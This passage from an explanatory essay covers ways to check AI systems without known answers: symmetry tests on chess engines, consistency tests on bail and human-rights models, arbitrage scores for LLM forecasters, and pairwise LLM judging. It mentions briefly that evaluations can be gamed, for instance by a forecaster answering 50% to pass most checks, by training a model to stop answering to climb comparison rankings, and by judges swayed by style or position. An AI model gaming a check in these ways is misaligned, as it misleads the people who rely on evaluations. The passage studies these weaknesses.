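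Leela's consistency improved slowly as it searched longer. Under the recommended-move rule, gaps above 0.05 appeared in 53.9% of positions with a single node, 19.5% with 400 nodes and 6.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes cut the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the gap.

Playing strength was a poor guide to consistency. Fluri and colleagues also tested two versions of Stockfish, another leading engine, and set the length of their searches so that each played about as well as Leela. Under board transformations, the neural-network version had gaps above 0.5 on 1.8% of positions, while the version with expert-written rules had them on only 0.4%. The rule-based version rates positions less accurately before searching, but it made up for this by searching about 50 times as many nodes. When they cut its search to the other version's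 node count, its failure rate rose to 6.9%.

### Searching for violations

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures, so Fluri and colleagues wrote a genetic algorithm. It started from 1,000 random pawnless positions and kept those whose ratings changed the most when the board was rotated 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations before starting again. It examined 50,000 positions in total, the same number as the random search used for comparison.

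At 1,600 search nodes, the random search found gaps above 0.75 on 0.01% of positions and the genetic algorithm found them on 0.09%, nine times as many. Fluri and colleagues had put the improvement at up to 40 times in their earlier post, but they give nine in the latest version of the paper, from October 2023. That figure is rough, since 0.01% of 50,000 positions is only about five. Two further runs of the genetic algorithm found gaps this large on 0.2% and 0.08% of positions. The random search did better on small gaps, finding gaps above 0.05 on 15.0% of its positions, against 8.9% for the genetic algorithm, which was looking for large ones.

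If a judge draws positions at random from real games, the failure rate estimates how often the engine contradicts itself in real play. A search for the worst cases deliberately visits the positions where the engine is weakest, so its failure rate doesn't estimate that. It shows what an opponent or an unlucky user might run into.

### When a violation is not a fault worth fixing

Other researchers have disputed how much these chess results matter. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues used similar rules on Stockfish and reported many inconsistencies. *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) reproduced those results, then changed the conditions. The original study had made Stockfish look only ten half-moves ahead, on positions that included randomly generated ones. Four strong players interviewed for the 2025 paper all considered ten too few for any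 purpose. When Stockfish looked 20 half-moves ahead on 21,000 positions from real games, violations of one symmetry rule fell to an average of 3.4% over a range of thresholds, and came close to zero when the threshold was more than 0.3 of a pawn.

Martin and colleagues also traced the violations to the order in which Stockfish considers legal moves, which changes when the board is rotated. The order affects which lines the engine explores, because it skips those that look irrelevant given what it has already searched. When they altered the program to use the same order for both boards, a search of ten half-moves no longer produced any gap in 95% of the random positions that had shown one, and in about 64% of the real ones. At 20 half-moves, the same change completely removed no more than a tenth of the gaps, though it reduced about half to less than 0.4 of a pawn. They concluded that the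 inconsistency is "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines search, and that fixing it would slow the engine down without making it play better.

The checks are still logically sound, since two different ratings of equivalent positions can't both be right. But Stockfish's developers already know that ratings from a shallow search are rough, and a violation gives them nothing to fix. It is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a particular rating. If the rating changes a lot when the board is rotated, the engine hasn't searched far enough to settle the question, and the user can let it run longer. The usefulness of a violation therefore depends on what the judge would do about it, and the test should use the same settings and kinds of input as the system will meet in practice.

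### Legal decisions

Court decisions, by contrast, are hard to grade because people disagree about the right answer. Fluri and colleagues point out that simple moral rules help a judge much more in comparing decisions than in assessing a single one. People may argue about whether a particular defendant deserves bail, but few would argue that another conviction should improve the defendant's chances.

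Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, whether each of 1,560 people from American arrest data should get bail. The model could answer yes, no or undecided. The researchers also wrote ten altered versions of each person's record, five with fewer or less serious offences and five with more offences or more serious ones. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but answered yes or undecided on a worse one. For example, it refused bail to a 23-year-old man charged with child negligence when he had one previous conviction, but granted it when he had two.

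Ten of the 78 inconsistencies were switches between yes and no, and the rest were milder, involving "undecided". With a setting that made the model's answers more random, the total was 21. The rates were low, probably because each record contained only a few facts, which makes it easy for a model to apply a simple rule. A model that applied a simple but unjust rule would have passed every test.

Fluri and colleagues kept the rule strict by asking about bail. Earlier studies had used the same data to ask whether a person would commit another crime within two years. An additional past crime could conceivably lower the true chance of that, so a model whose prediction fell might be right. For bail, the rule is a principle of fairness that few would dispute, rather than a plausible assumption about behaviour.

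In their other legal experiment, Fluri and colleagues used a small language model trained to predict from the facts of a case whether the European Convention on Human Rights had been violated. It was right about 82% of the time. They reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. When they picked the fact at random, the predictions were very stable and switched only where the model's original probability was close to 50%.

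They then used the model's internal calculations to find the fact it weighted most, and reworded that fact. Of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, 50% now switched to a violation, while only 7% switched the other way. A judge who had tried only random rewordings would have concluded that the model was reliable. The difference also shows that the model leans towards finding a violation, which a count of switches alone would not have shown.

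Both legal models are obsolete, so the rates are of historical interest. The more lasting lesson is that the result can depend heavily on the choice of test case, as it did with the genetic algorithm in chess.

### Programs that test and correct themselves

For some mathematical functions, a checker can use related answers to correct errors as well as find contradictions. In *Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems*, Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) showed how a checker who can't compute a function can test a program meant to compute it, and then recover correct values from a program that is sometimes wrong.

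The simplest case is a linear function, one where f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y). Suppose a program P is meant to multiply any number from 0 to 999 by 37 and keep the last three digits. The checker can add and subtract, also keeping only the last three digits, but can't multiply. To test P, the checker picks x and y at random and sees whether P(x) + P(y) equals P(x + y). If P is wrong on 5% of inputs, each of the three values has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the test fails at most 15% of the time.

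To correct P at a particular x, the checker picks a random number r and computes P(x + r) − P(r). If both values are right, the difference is f(x). For example, suppose P always returns 445 for 12, although 12 × 37 is 444. With r = 600, the checker gets P(612) = 644 and P(600) = 200, and the difference is 444, the right answer.

The correction works because r and x + r are each equally likely to be any of the 1,000 numbers, whatever x is. Each therefore has a 5% chance of being one of the inputs that P gets wrong, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 10%. That bound holds even though the two inputs are related. The checker can then repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take a majority vote. With three corrected values, the vote can go wrong only if at least two of them are wrong, which has a probability of at most

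3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%. With five it is under 1%. As Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains, the checker can choose any level of confidence short of certainty and still reach it efficiently.

The 3% applies to every input, including those that P always gets wrong. Running P on 12 × 37 three times would have produced the same wrong answer, 445, each time, but the corrector never has to run P on that input. Fresh random numbers also make the errors independent from one attempt to the next, whereas a judge comparing several models has to assume that their errors are independent.

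All this requires P to be right on most inputs, which the test can partly establish. Blum and colleagues proved that a program that rarely fails the test must agree with a linear function on most inputs. The guarantee is easiest to state for functions that turn a string of bits into a single bit, which Raskhodnikova (2020) covers in *Sublinear Algorithms*. If such a function differs from every linear function on more than 5% of inputs, it has more than a 5% chance of failing each random test, so it passes 90 tests in a row less than 1% of the time, however many possible inputs there are.

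But the test shows only that P is close to some linear function, which need not be the intended one. A program that multiplied by 36 would pass every test, and so would one that always returned 0, because both functions are linear. The corrector would then recover the values of the wrong function. To rule this out, the checker needs some ground truth. In the multiplication example, one correct value is enough. If the checker is given f(1) = 37, a corrected value of 36 at 1 reveals the error. The checker has to use the corrected value because P might be right on most inputs but wrong at 1.

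Few of the questions that people ask language models can be broken up in this way. The method needs an exact equation that links the original question to others that look like random questions, however unusual the original is. It also needs a program that answers each question without regard to the rest. Rotating a chessboard provides an exact equation, but an odd position is still odd after rotation, so the engine may misjudge both versions for the same reason. A paraphrase has the same weakness. A rule that leads to a quite different question is therefore likely to catch more errors than one that restates the original.

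## Scoring inconsistency and checking the score against outcomes

A judge can learn from a count of violations that a system makes mistakes, but not whether a system with fewer violations is right more often. Forecasts let a judge test this, because they can be scored for consistency right away and for accuracy once the outcomes are known.

### Early results

In 2023 Fluri and colleagues put 380 questions about the future, along with reworded and related versions, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They tested the rules for negation, paraphrase and quantities that can move in only one direction, and added Bayes' rule. For any two events A and B, that rule requires

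P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A)

where P(A | B) is the probability of A if B happens. Each side is the probability that both events happen. The team rated every violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong if the rating was above 0.2. For a question and its opposite, the rating was the amount by which the two probabilities missed a total of 1.

| Rule | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
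|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| One-way quantities | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 was far more consistent except on Bayes' rule, which links four forecasts. The team asked exactly the same question four times and found that chance variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

Both models are long out of date. The experiment's questions hadn't resolved, so nobody could compare consistency with accuracy. Each rule also had its own scale (a difference for negation, a rank correlation for one-way quantities, a square root for Bayes' rule), so a rating of 0.2 on one rule didn't mean the same as 0.2 on another.

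### From a question to a score

In December 2024, Paleka and colleagues published an automated pipeline to address both problems. They began with questions whose outcomes they knew. Of these, 242 came from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus, and a language model had written the other 1,000 from news articles. All resolved between May and August 2024, after the tested models' training data ended.

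GPT-4o then turned these base questions into sets of related ones. A set might contain a question and its opposite, or two questions along with "Will both happen?" and "Will either happen?" Random pairing would combine unrelated events, such as SpaceX's valuation and a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production, so a model rated how relevant the questions in each combination were to each other, and the pipeline kept the 200 highest-rated combinations for each rule. A further check rejected sets whose questions didn't have the intended relation, for example because the small print of an "opposite" question left some outcomes uncovered. The forecaster answered each remaining question without seeing the others, and the pipeline scored the answers.

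The main score treats each forecast as the price of a bet. If the forecasts are inconsistent, a bettor can combine bets to profit whatever happens, which philosophers call a Dutch book. If prices were fixed, the bettor could make unlimited money by repeating these bets, so Paleka and colleagues imagine a dealer who changes the price as people bet. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives ln(q/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. One of these is a gain and the other a loss. The arbitrage score is the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee.

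Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, and the bettor moves both to 50%. The bettor loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the one that happens and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the other, for a profit of 0.041 whichever one happens.

For any forecast a of an event and forecast b of its opposite, the score is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If a and b add up to 1, the expression inside the outer brackets equals 1 and the score is 0. With forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, the expression equals √0.2 + √0.3 = 0.995, which gives a score of about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation.

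| Forecast of the event | Forecast of its opposite | Distance of the total from 1 | Arbitrage score | Frequentist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

The fourth row is much worse than the second, even though the plain difference is the same for both. In the second row, the two forecasts put the event's chance at 50% and 40%. In the fourth, they put the chance that the event won't happen at 11% and 1%, so an insurer would charge eleven times as much on one forecast as on the other. The arbitrage score is also in the same unit for every rule, so a judge can average it across rules. Tiny gaps like the one in the first row barely affect the score, so a model isn't penalized much for varying slightly from one run to the next.

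The frequentist score in the last column makes a different comparison. It imagines a forecaster who runs a good simulation of the world many times for each question and reports how often the event occurs. Even that forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance. The score divides the observed gap by a measure of this chance variation:

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001)

The 0.001 prevents division by zero when a forecaster is certain. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold for a violation at about 0.13, so the two scores flag roughly the same pairs.

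OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed the arbitrage threshold on 58% of the negation pairs built from the forecasting sites and 52% of those built from the news.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

The usual measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and answering 50% to everything scores exactly 0.25.

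For each of ten rules, Paleka and colleagues calculated the correlation between forecasters' average inconsistency and their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means the less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The table gives the correlations for the arbitrage score. Its last column gives the result for an imaginary forecaster who answers 50% to every question.

| Rule | Forecasting sites | News | Always answering 50% |
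|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | passes |
| P(A) = P(A, reworded) | 0.57 | 0.13 | passes |
| If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | passes |
| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | passes |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | passes |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | passes |
| P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 0.20 | −0.11 | passes |
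| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | fails |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | fails |
| The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | fails |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 | |

With the frequentist score, the correlations for all ten rules together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66.

The best single rule was the one for conditional probabilities. If a party has a 50% chance of winning an election and a 60% chance of passing a tax bill if it wins, the chance that it does both must be 30%. The negation rule did much worse. On the news questions, forecasters who broke it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

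The last column shows a possible reason. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes the checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence (the seventh rule in the table). By similar arithmetic, this forecaster passes seven of the ten rules. For example, 50% and 50% add up to 1, and 50% is no greater than 50%. A forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass most of the checks, and one who knows little can do well by staying close to 50%. Always answering 50% fails the rule for conditional probabilities, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The arbitrage score on that rule is about 0.07, worse than any score in the table of negation pairs. On the news questions, the three rules that this forecaster fails had the three highest correlations with accuracy, though one of them correlated poorly on the questions from forecasting sites.

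No set of consistency rules can catch every bad forecaster. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) give the example of someone certain that all stocks will rise by exactly 150%, whose forecasts are perfectly consistent but almost certainly wrong.

The correlations also rest on little data. Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, leaving at most 14, several of which were the same model with a different prompt. Even if all 14 were independent, the true value behind a measured correlation of 0.60 could be from about 0.1 to 0.86, and the true value behind one of −0.36 could be from −0.75 to 0.21. Both negation results could therefore come from the same weak positive relation. The 0.92 is much more precise, with a range of 0.76 to 0.98, but it is somewhat inflated because it belongs to the best of ten rules, picked after seeing the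 results.

Better models may also be better at both consistency and forecasting. To check this, Paleka and colleagues compared the models' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam that doesn't test consistency. The correlation was 0.55 on the forecasting-site questions and 0.38 on the news questions. For the arbitrage score across all ten rules, it was only a little higher, at 0.62 and 0.49. A judge could have learned nearly as much from the exam results about which of these models forecast best. The conditional-probability rule did add some information, and unlike an exam, it can be applied to the questions the judge cares about.

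A correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy across forecasters helps a judge choose a forecaster, but it doesn't show that a given forecaster's inconsistent answers are the least accurate ones. Researchers have tried removing inconsistencies to test whether this improves individual forecasts.

### Repairing inconsistent forecasts

Calculating the arbitrage score also produces a set of consistent forecasts, which are the prices to which the bettor moves the market. Paleka and colleagues use these prices in a system called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates related questions, prompts a base model for a separate forecast on each question, including the original, and replaces the original forecast with the bettor's price. It can then repeat the process on its own output.

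Applying all ten rules once would take 49 model calls per question, and each further round multiplies that by 49, so the team tested only a few combinations. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model.

| Rule used for the repair | Failures on that rule | Average arbitrage score, all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
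| Negation | from 43% to 9% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | from 27% to 3% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | from 43% to 6% and from 27% to 2% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | from 27% to 20% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair reduced failures on the rule it targeted. But repairing negation more than doubled the inconsistency score on the conditional-probability rule, from 0.062 to 0.131, and made the forecasts less accurate. The paraphrase and expected-evidence versions improved the Brier score by about 5% and 6%, respectively. The paraphrase repair in effect averages the forecasts for several wordings, which tends to cancel random errors even if consistency itself has no effect on accuracy. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the repairs did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other rules.

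The bettor's profit is guaranteed, and if accuracy is measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the repair always improves the total for the set by exactly the arbitrage score. But the improvement may go entirely to the related question. When a forecaster gives 60% to both an event and its opposite, the repair changes both forecasts to 50%. If the event happens, the forecast for its opposite has improved, but the forecast the user asked for has worsened from 60% to 50%.

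Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, use an election to illustrate the same difficulty. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest change that removes the contradiction is to set both at 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the change makes it less accurate. The combined squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who needed only the first forecast is worse off.

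They tested several repairs on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions and a model judge filtered them. The team reviewed 150 of the approved sets by hand and found that all had the intended relation, so current models seem able to write and filter these questions.

Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model with no special training to reconcile the forecasts also removed every violation, but made the Brier score 4.0% worse. Averaging ten separate runs of the forecaster on the same question improved the score most, by 6.6%, but left about half the inconsistency.

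The most accurate method was a smaller model that the team had trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. It improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut inconsistency by 82% to 90%, depending on the rule. When the team left out the reasoning, the improvement in accuracy shrank to 2.7%, about the same as from the mechanical repair. Yuan and colleagues explain, convincingly, that the numbers show a conflict but the reasoning contains evidence about which forecast to trust. However, their model had also learned from the outcomes of past events, so a judge with no outcomes to train on can't copy the method as it stands.

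### Results from newer models

Training a model to forecast accurately doesn't make it more consistent on every rule. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on about 52,000 questions drawn from the news, rewarding correct and well-calibrated answers. They then tested it on consistency checks that Paleka and colleagues had built from questions resolving by 2028, for which nobody can calculate a Brier score yet.

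The trained model, OpenForecaster-8B, was more accurate on the questions that had resolved. On the 2028 questions, its average arbitrage score fell by 15% and its frequentist score by 4%. The paper's main text gives larger falls, of 44% and 19%, which do not match its detailed results. The arbitrage score on the rule for "both A and B" fell by 75%, but the score on negation rose by 46%. This is a second case in which the simplest check moved the opposite way from accuracy. A judge who tested only negation would have concluded that the training made the model worse.

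Andrews and Sarkar came closest to repeating the original comparison on current models, testing 15 of them, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in each of four ranges, or in some combination of them. The models answered about each of the 14 events per stock in a separate session. Andrews and Sarkar then calculated the profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked, at fixed prices. In one case, a model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33%, but gave the two combined 81.67% instead of 78.33%. By betting a third of a dollar on each of the two ranges and a third against the combination, the bettor would gain 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

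The guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar ranked the models by consistency and by Brier score, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91.

That is encouraging, but the test covers only one narrow kind of forecast. It includes no conditional probabilities, so it does not repeat the best result from 2024. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, and a model that remembered them would look both accurate and consistent. However, the Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, so none of the models can have remembered much. The narrow range also makes the ranking less informative, because a hundredfold difference in consistency went with a difference of only about 10% in the Brier score. As in 2024, general ability could explain both consistency and accuracy.

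Consistency was much easier to measure than accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar could confidently separate 101 of the 105 pairs of models by guaranteed profit, but only 32 by Brier score. A judge can therefore detect a difference in consistency with far fewer questions, but cannot assume that it reflects a difference in accuracy that matters.

The scores also depend heavily on how the judge asks. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions in one message, almost all the inconsistency disappeared, presumably because the model could make its answers add up. When they asked the questions separately, adding an irrelevant remark from the user, such as a phone battery being at 70%, increased inconsistency. Naming the company and adding a news headline also increased it, although the headline might have been useful evidence. A judge comparing two models should therefore ask both models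 each question in the same words and in a separate session.

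## Asking a weak judge which of two answers is better

The laws of probability link one forecast to another, but no similar rules link two essays, summaries or experiment plans. A judge can still compare two of them and say which is better, and a weak judge can give more useful judgments this way than by grading each answer alone.

### Why comparing can help

Suppose answer A is 1 point better than answer B, and the judge's scores contain two kinds of error. One kind affects a single answer, for example when the judge overlooks a mistake in it, and has a standard deviation of 1. The other kind affects every answer the judge scores on the same occasion, perhaps because the judge is in a lenient mood or has misread the question, and has a standard deviation of 2.

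If the judge scores the answers on separate occasions, the difference between the scores contains four errors, two of each kind. Its standard deviation is √(1² + 1² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.2. With normally distributed errors, A gets the higher score about 62% of the time. If the judge compares the answers side by side, the second kind of error shifts both scores by the same amount and cancels. The standard deviation falls to √2, or about 1.4, and the judge prefers A about 76% of the time.

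This gain comes only from errors that change between occasions. A judge who always scores 2 points too high adds the same amount to both answers, even when scoring them months apart, so the error doesn't change their order. The same error does harm when the judge compares a score with a fixed standard, as in marking an answer right or wrong.

Comparing two answers can also reveal differences that are lost when each is scored separately. A judge that would rate one answer 7.4 and another 7.1 will give both a 7 if it has to use whole numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found that such ties are common. GPT-5 scored replies to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. It could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different ones, and two similar replies to the same prompt tied 67% of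 the time.

Landesberg then had GPT-5 directly compare the two replies in each of 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%. Measured against reference scores supplied with the data, GPT-5 captured 61.2% of the possible improvement over random choice, up from 21.1%. In 3,662 of the pairs, GPT-5's scores had tied although the reference scores differed. When it compared these pairs directly, it named a winner 98% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy, so it could evidently detect differences that its scores didn't show. The overall figures are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply.

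Better scoring can recover some of the same information. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had judges use a 100-point scale, then averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs in which scores and direct comparison disagreed fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The idea is much older than language models. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. The example above, with its normally distributed errors, is a version of that law. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from Thurstone to schools today, where some teachers compare pieces of work two at a time instead of marking each one.

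Researchers who compare language models mostly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor i a strength θᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ))

Competitors of equal strength each win half the time, and one whose strength is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. The odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable, so the judge doesn't have to compare every pair.

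Adding 5 to every strength changes none of the probabilities. The strengths therefore measure the competitors only relative to each other, and the best of them may still be bad.

### Ranking models with a judge that can't answer the questions

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, tested whether a ranking built from comparisons matches a ranking by accuracy. They used five benchmarks with known answers:

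- MMLU-Pro, with hard questions from many subjects
- GPQA Diamond, with graduate-level science questions
- SimpleQA, with short factual questions
- GSM8K, with school mathematics
- BIG-Bench Hard, with a mixture of reasoning tasks

For multiple-choice benchmarks, they removed the options so that models had to write out an answer. They ranked 10 to 27 models on each benchmark.

Remeli and Hardt showed the judge two models' answers to the same question, without a reference answer, and had it choose the one it was more confident was correct. They ranked the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to these choices, then counted how many pairs of models were in the opposite order from their accuracy. A random ranking would get half the pairs wrong on average. They also ranked the models by the grades the same judge gave each answer on its own.

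With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as the judge, comparisons misordered only 6% to 9% of the pairs of models on four of the benchmarks. Direct grading did slightly better on all four, where gpt-oss-20b itself ranked in the top half of the models. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b answered only 4.9% of the questions correctly, and comparisons did better than direct grading. Of the 55 pairs formed by the 11 models, its comparisons misordered 11 (20%) and its grades misordered 21 (38.2%).

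The next table shows all five judges on SimpleQA, with rank correlations converted to the share of misordered pairs where necessary.

| Judge | Judge's own accuracy | Pairs misordered by comparison | Pairs misordered by grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| phi-4 | 4.5% | 42% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4.9% | 20% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.8% | 15% | 17% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 9.6% | 38% | 16% |
| o3 | 59.3% | 9% | 2% |

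With the stronger judges, the choice of method made little difference. With gpt-oss-120b, the rank correlation with accuracy, averaged over the five benchmarks, was 0.83 for both methods. With o3, it was 0.82 for comparison and 0.85 for grading.

The result for phi-4 overstates the advantage of comparison. On SimpleQA, Remeli and Hardt measured accuracy only on questions that a model had tried to answer. As a grader, phi-4 marked 77% of the non-answers as incorrect, which lowered the scores of models that decline to answer when unsure. Non-answers didn't affect its comparisons, because Remeli and Hardt had removed every pair that contained one.

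Gemma is the exception among the four weak judges. It accepted 91% of the attempted answers, so its grades were almost useless for deciding whether a particular answer was right. But it rejected 7.6% to 21.6% of the answers from each of the three least accurate models and only 1.2% to 2.2% from each of the three most accurate. Remeli and Hardt treat this as a lucky pattern in Gemma's errors. It also fits the agreeable judges described earlier, whose rejections are much more informative than their acceptances. Gemma was lenient with every model, so its leniency didn't spoil their ranking.

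The case for having weak judges compare two answers rather than grade one rests on results from four judges on one benchmark. Comparison was clearly better for two judges, slightly better for one and clearly worse for the other.

### Why a ranking does not certify an answer

A judge that knows so little can still rank models because a ranking averages over many questions. Let a and b be the accuracy of two models, and let c be the chance that the judge picks the right answer when exactly one of the two is right. Suppose the judge picks at random when both are right or both are wrong. The first model's expected share of wins is then

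½ + (a − b)(2c − 1)/2

If the models are right 40% and 30% of the time and c is 0.8, the better model wins 53% of the comparisons. Over enough questions, that small lead ranks the models correctly, and so would the lead from any c above 0.5.

But the formula depends only on the difference between a and b, so models that are right 90% and 80% of the time would also split the wins 53 to 47. Remeli and Hardt warn that the method can't detect "collective incompetence". If the models with accuracies of 40% and 30% err independently, the answer the judge prefers is right only 49% of the time.

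The assumption that the judge picks at random when both answers are right or both are wrong also matters, because about 58% of the comparisons in the experiment were of this kind. In the example, the figure is 54%. If the judge chose the weaker model's answer in 60% of those cases because of its style, the weaker model would win 52% of all comparisons and rank above the stronger one.

The judge's preferences on such pairs mostly favored the more accurate model. When Remeli and Hardt ranked the models using these comparisons alone, they put just 16% of model pairs in the wrong order on average. One reason the judge favored the more accurate models was what they call "echo", where a model gives its final answer and then keeps going, repeating phrases or inventing further questions. Less accurate models did this more often. To test whether echo influenced the judge, they took 500 pairs without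 it and added it to one answer in each. The judge, o3, preferred the first answer 65% of the time before the change, 29% when the first answer had echo, and 81% when the second did.

The rankings therefore partly measured whether a model stopped when it had finished, which correlated with accuracy among these models. A developer could move a model up the ranking by teaching it to stop, without making any more of its answers right. Remeli and Hardt didn't test models trained to win comparisons, but they found that correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own developer changed the rankings very little.

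When exactly one answer was right, adding echo had no clear effect on o3. But o3 is a strong judge, and a weak judge that can't tell which answer is right may base its choice on echo in those cases too.

### Picking the best answer to one question

Someone choosing among several answers to a single question can't average over hundreds of others, and Landesberg shows that a judge's overall record can be misleading for this task. Across all replies, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of that came from recognizing which prompts every model had answered poorly. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and choosing the top-scoring reply out of four achieved just 21% of the possible improvement over random choice.

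Comparison helped a great deal with two replies, but results with four were mixed. On 3,741 prompts for which some comparisons were available, adding them up raised the share of the improvement captured from 20.7% to 51.3%. Hardly any of these prompts had a comparison for every pair of replies, however. In a stricter test, the judge compared all six pairs for each prompt, and comparison did worse than scoring:

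| Judge | Prompts | Improvement captured by scoring | Improvement captured by comparing all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

These samples are small, and the two tests can't have been equally hard, because scoring with GPT-5 did much better here than in the main experiment. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a gain on pairs carries over to larger sets. One possible reason for the difference is that a comparison records only which reply won, while scores also record the size of the gap. A reply that narrowly beats two others and loses badly to a third gets the same credit for its wins as one that beat them by a wide margin.

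Forcing a judge to choose can also produce a winner when the answers hardly differ. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. When the same judges scored the answers separately, the averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and neither judge showed a significant overall preference. Yet on most pairs the judges picked the same winner nearly every time. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority, and for more than a quarter of the pairs, more than 20% did.

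A judge that wavers between two equally good answers isn't really making an error, but a single verdict from it isn't evidence that the answers differ. Repeating the comparison shows how firm a preference is, though it takes more calls to the judge. Even a firm preference can come from something other than the quality of the answers. GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the answer labelled first on 21 of the 29 pairs. Yagubyan interprets this as a bias towards the first position, but notes that GPT-4o-mini may also have been favouring answers it had written itself. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning reversed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

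### When the worse answer looks better

In the opening example, the judge's errors didn't systematically favor either answer. Now suppose that B is so well written that the judge overrates it by 1.5 points. A is still 1 point better, but it looks half a point worse. The judge ranks A first about 44% of the time when it scores the answers separately, but only about 36% of the time when it compares them side by side, because comparison removes noise that would sometimes have outweighed the bias.

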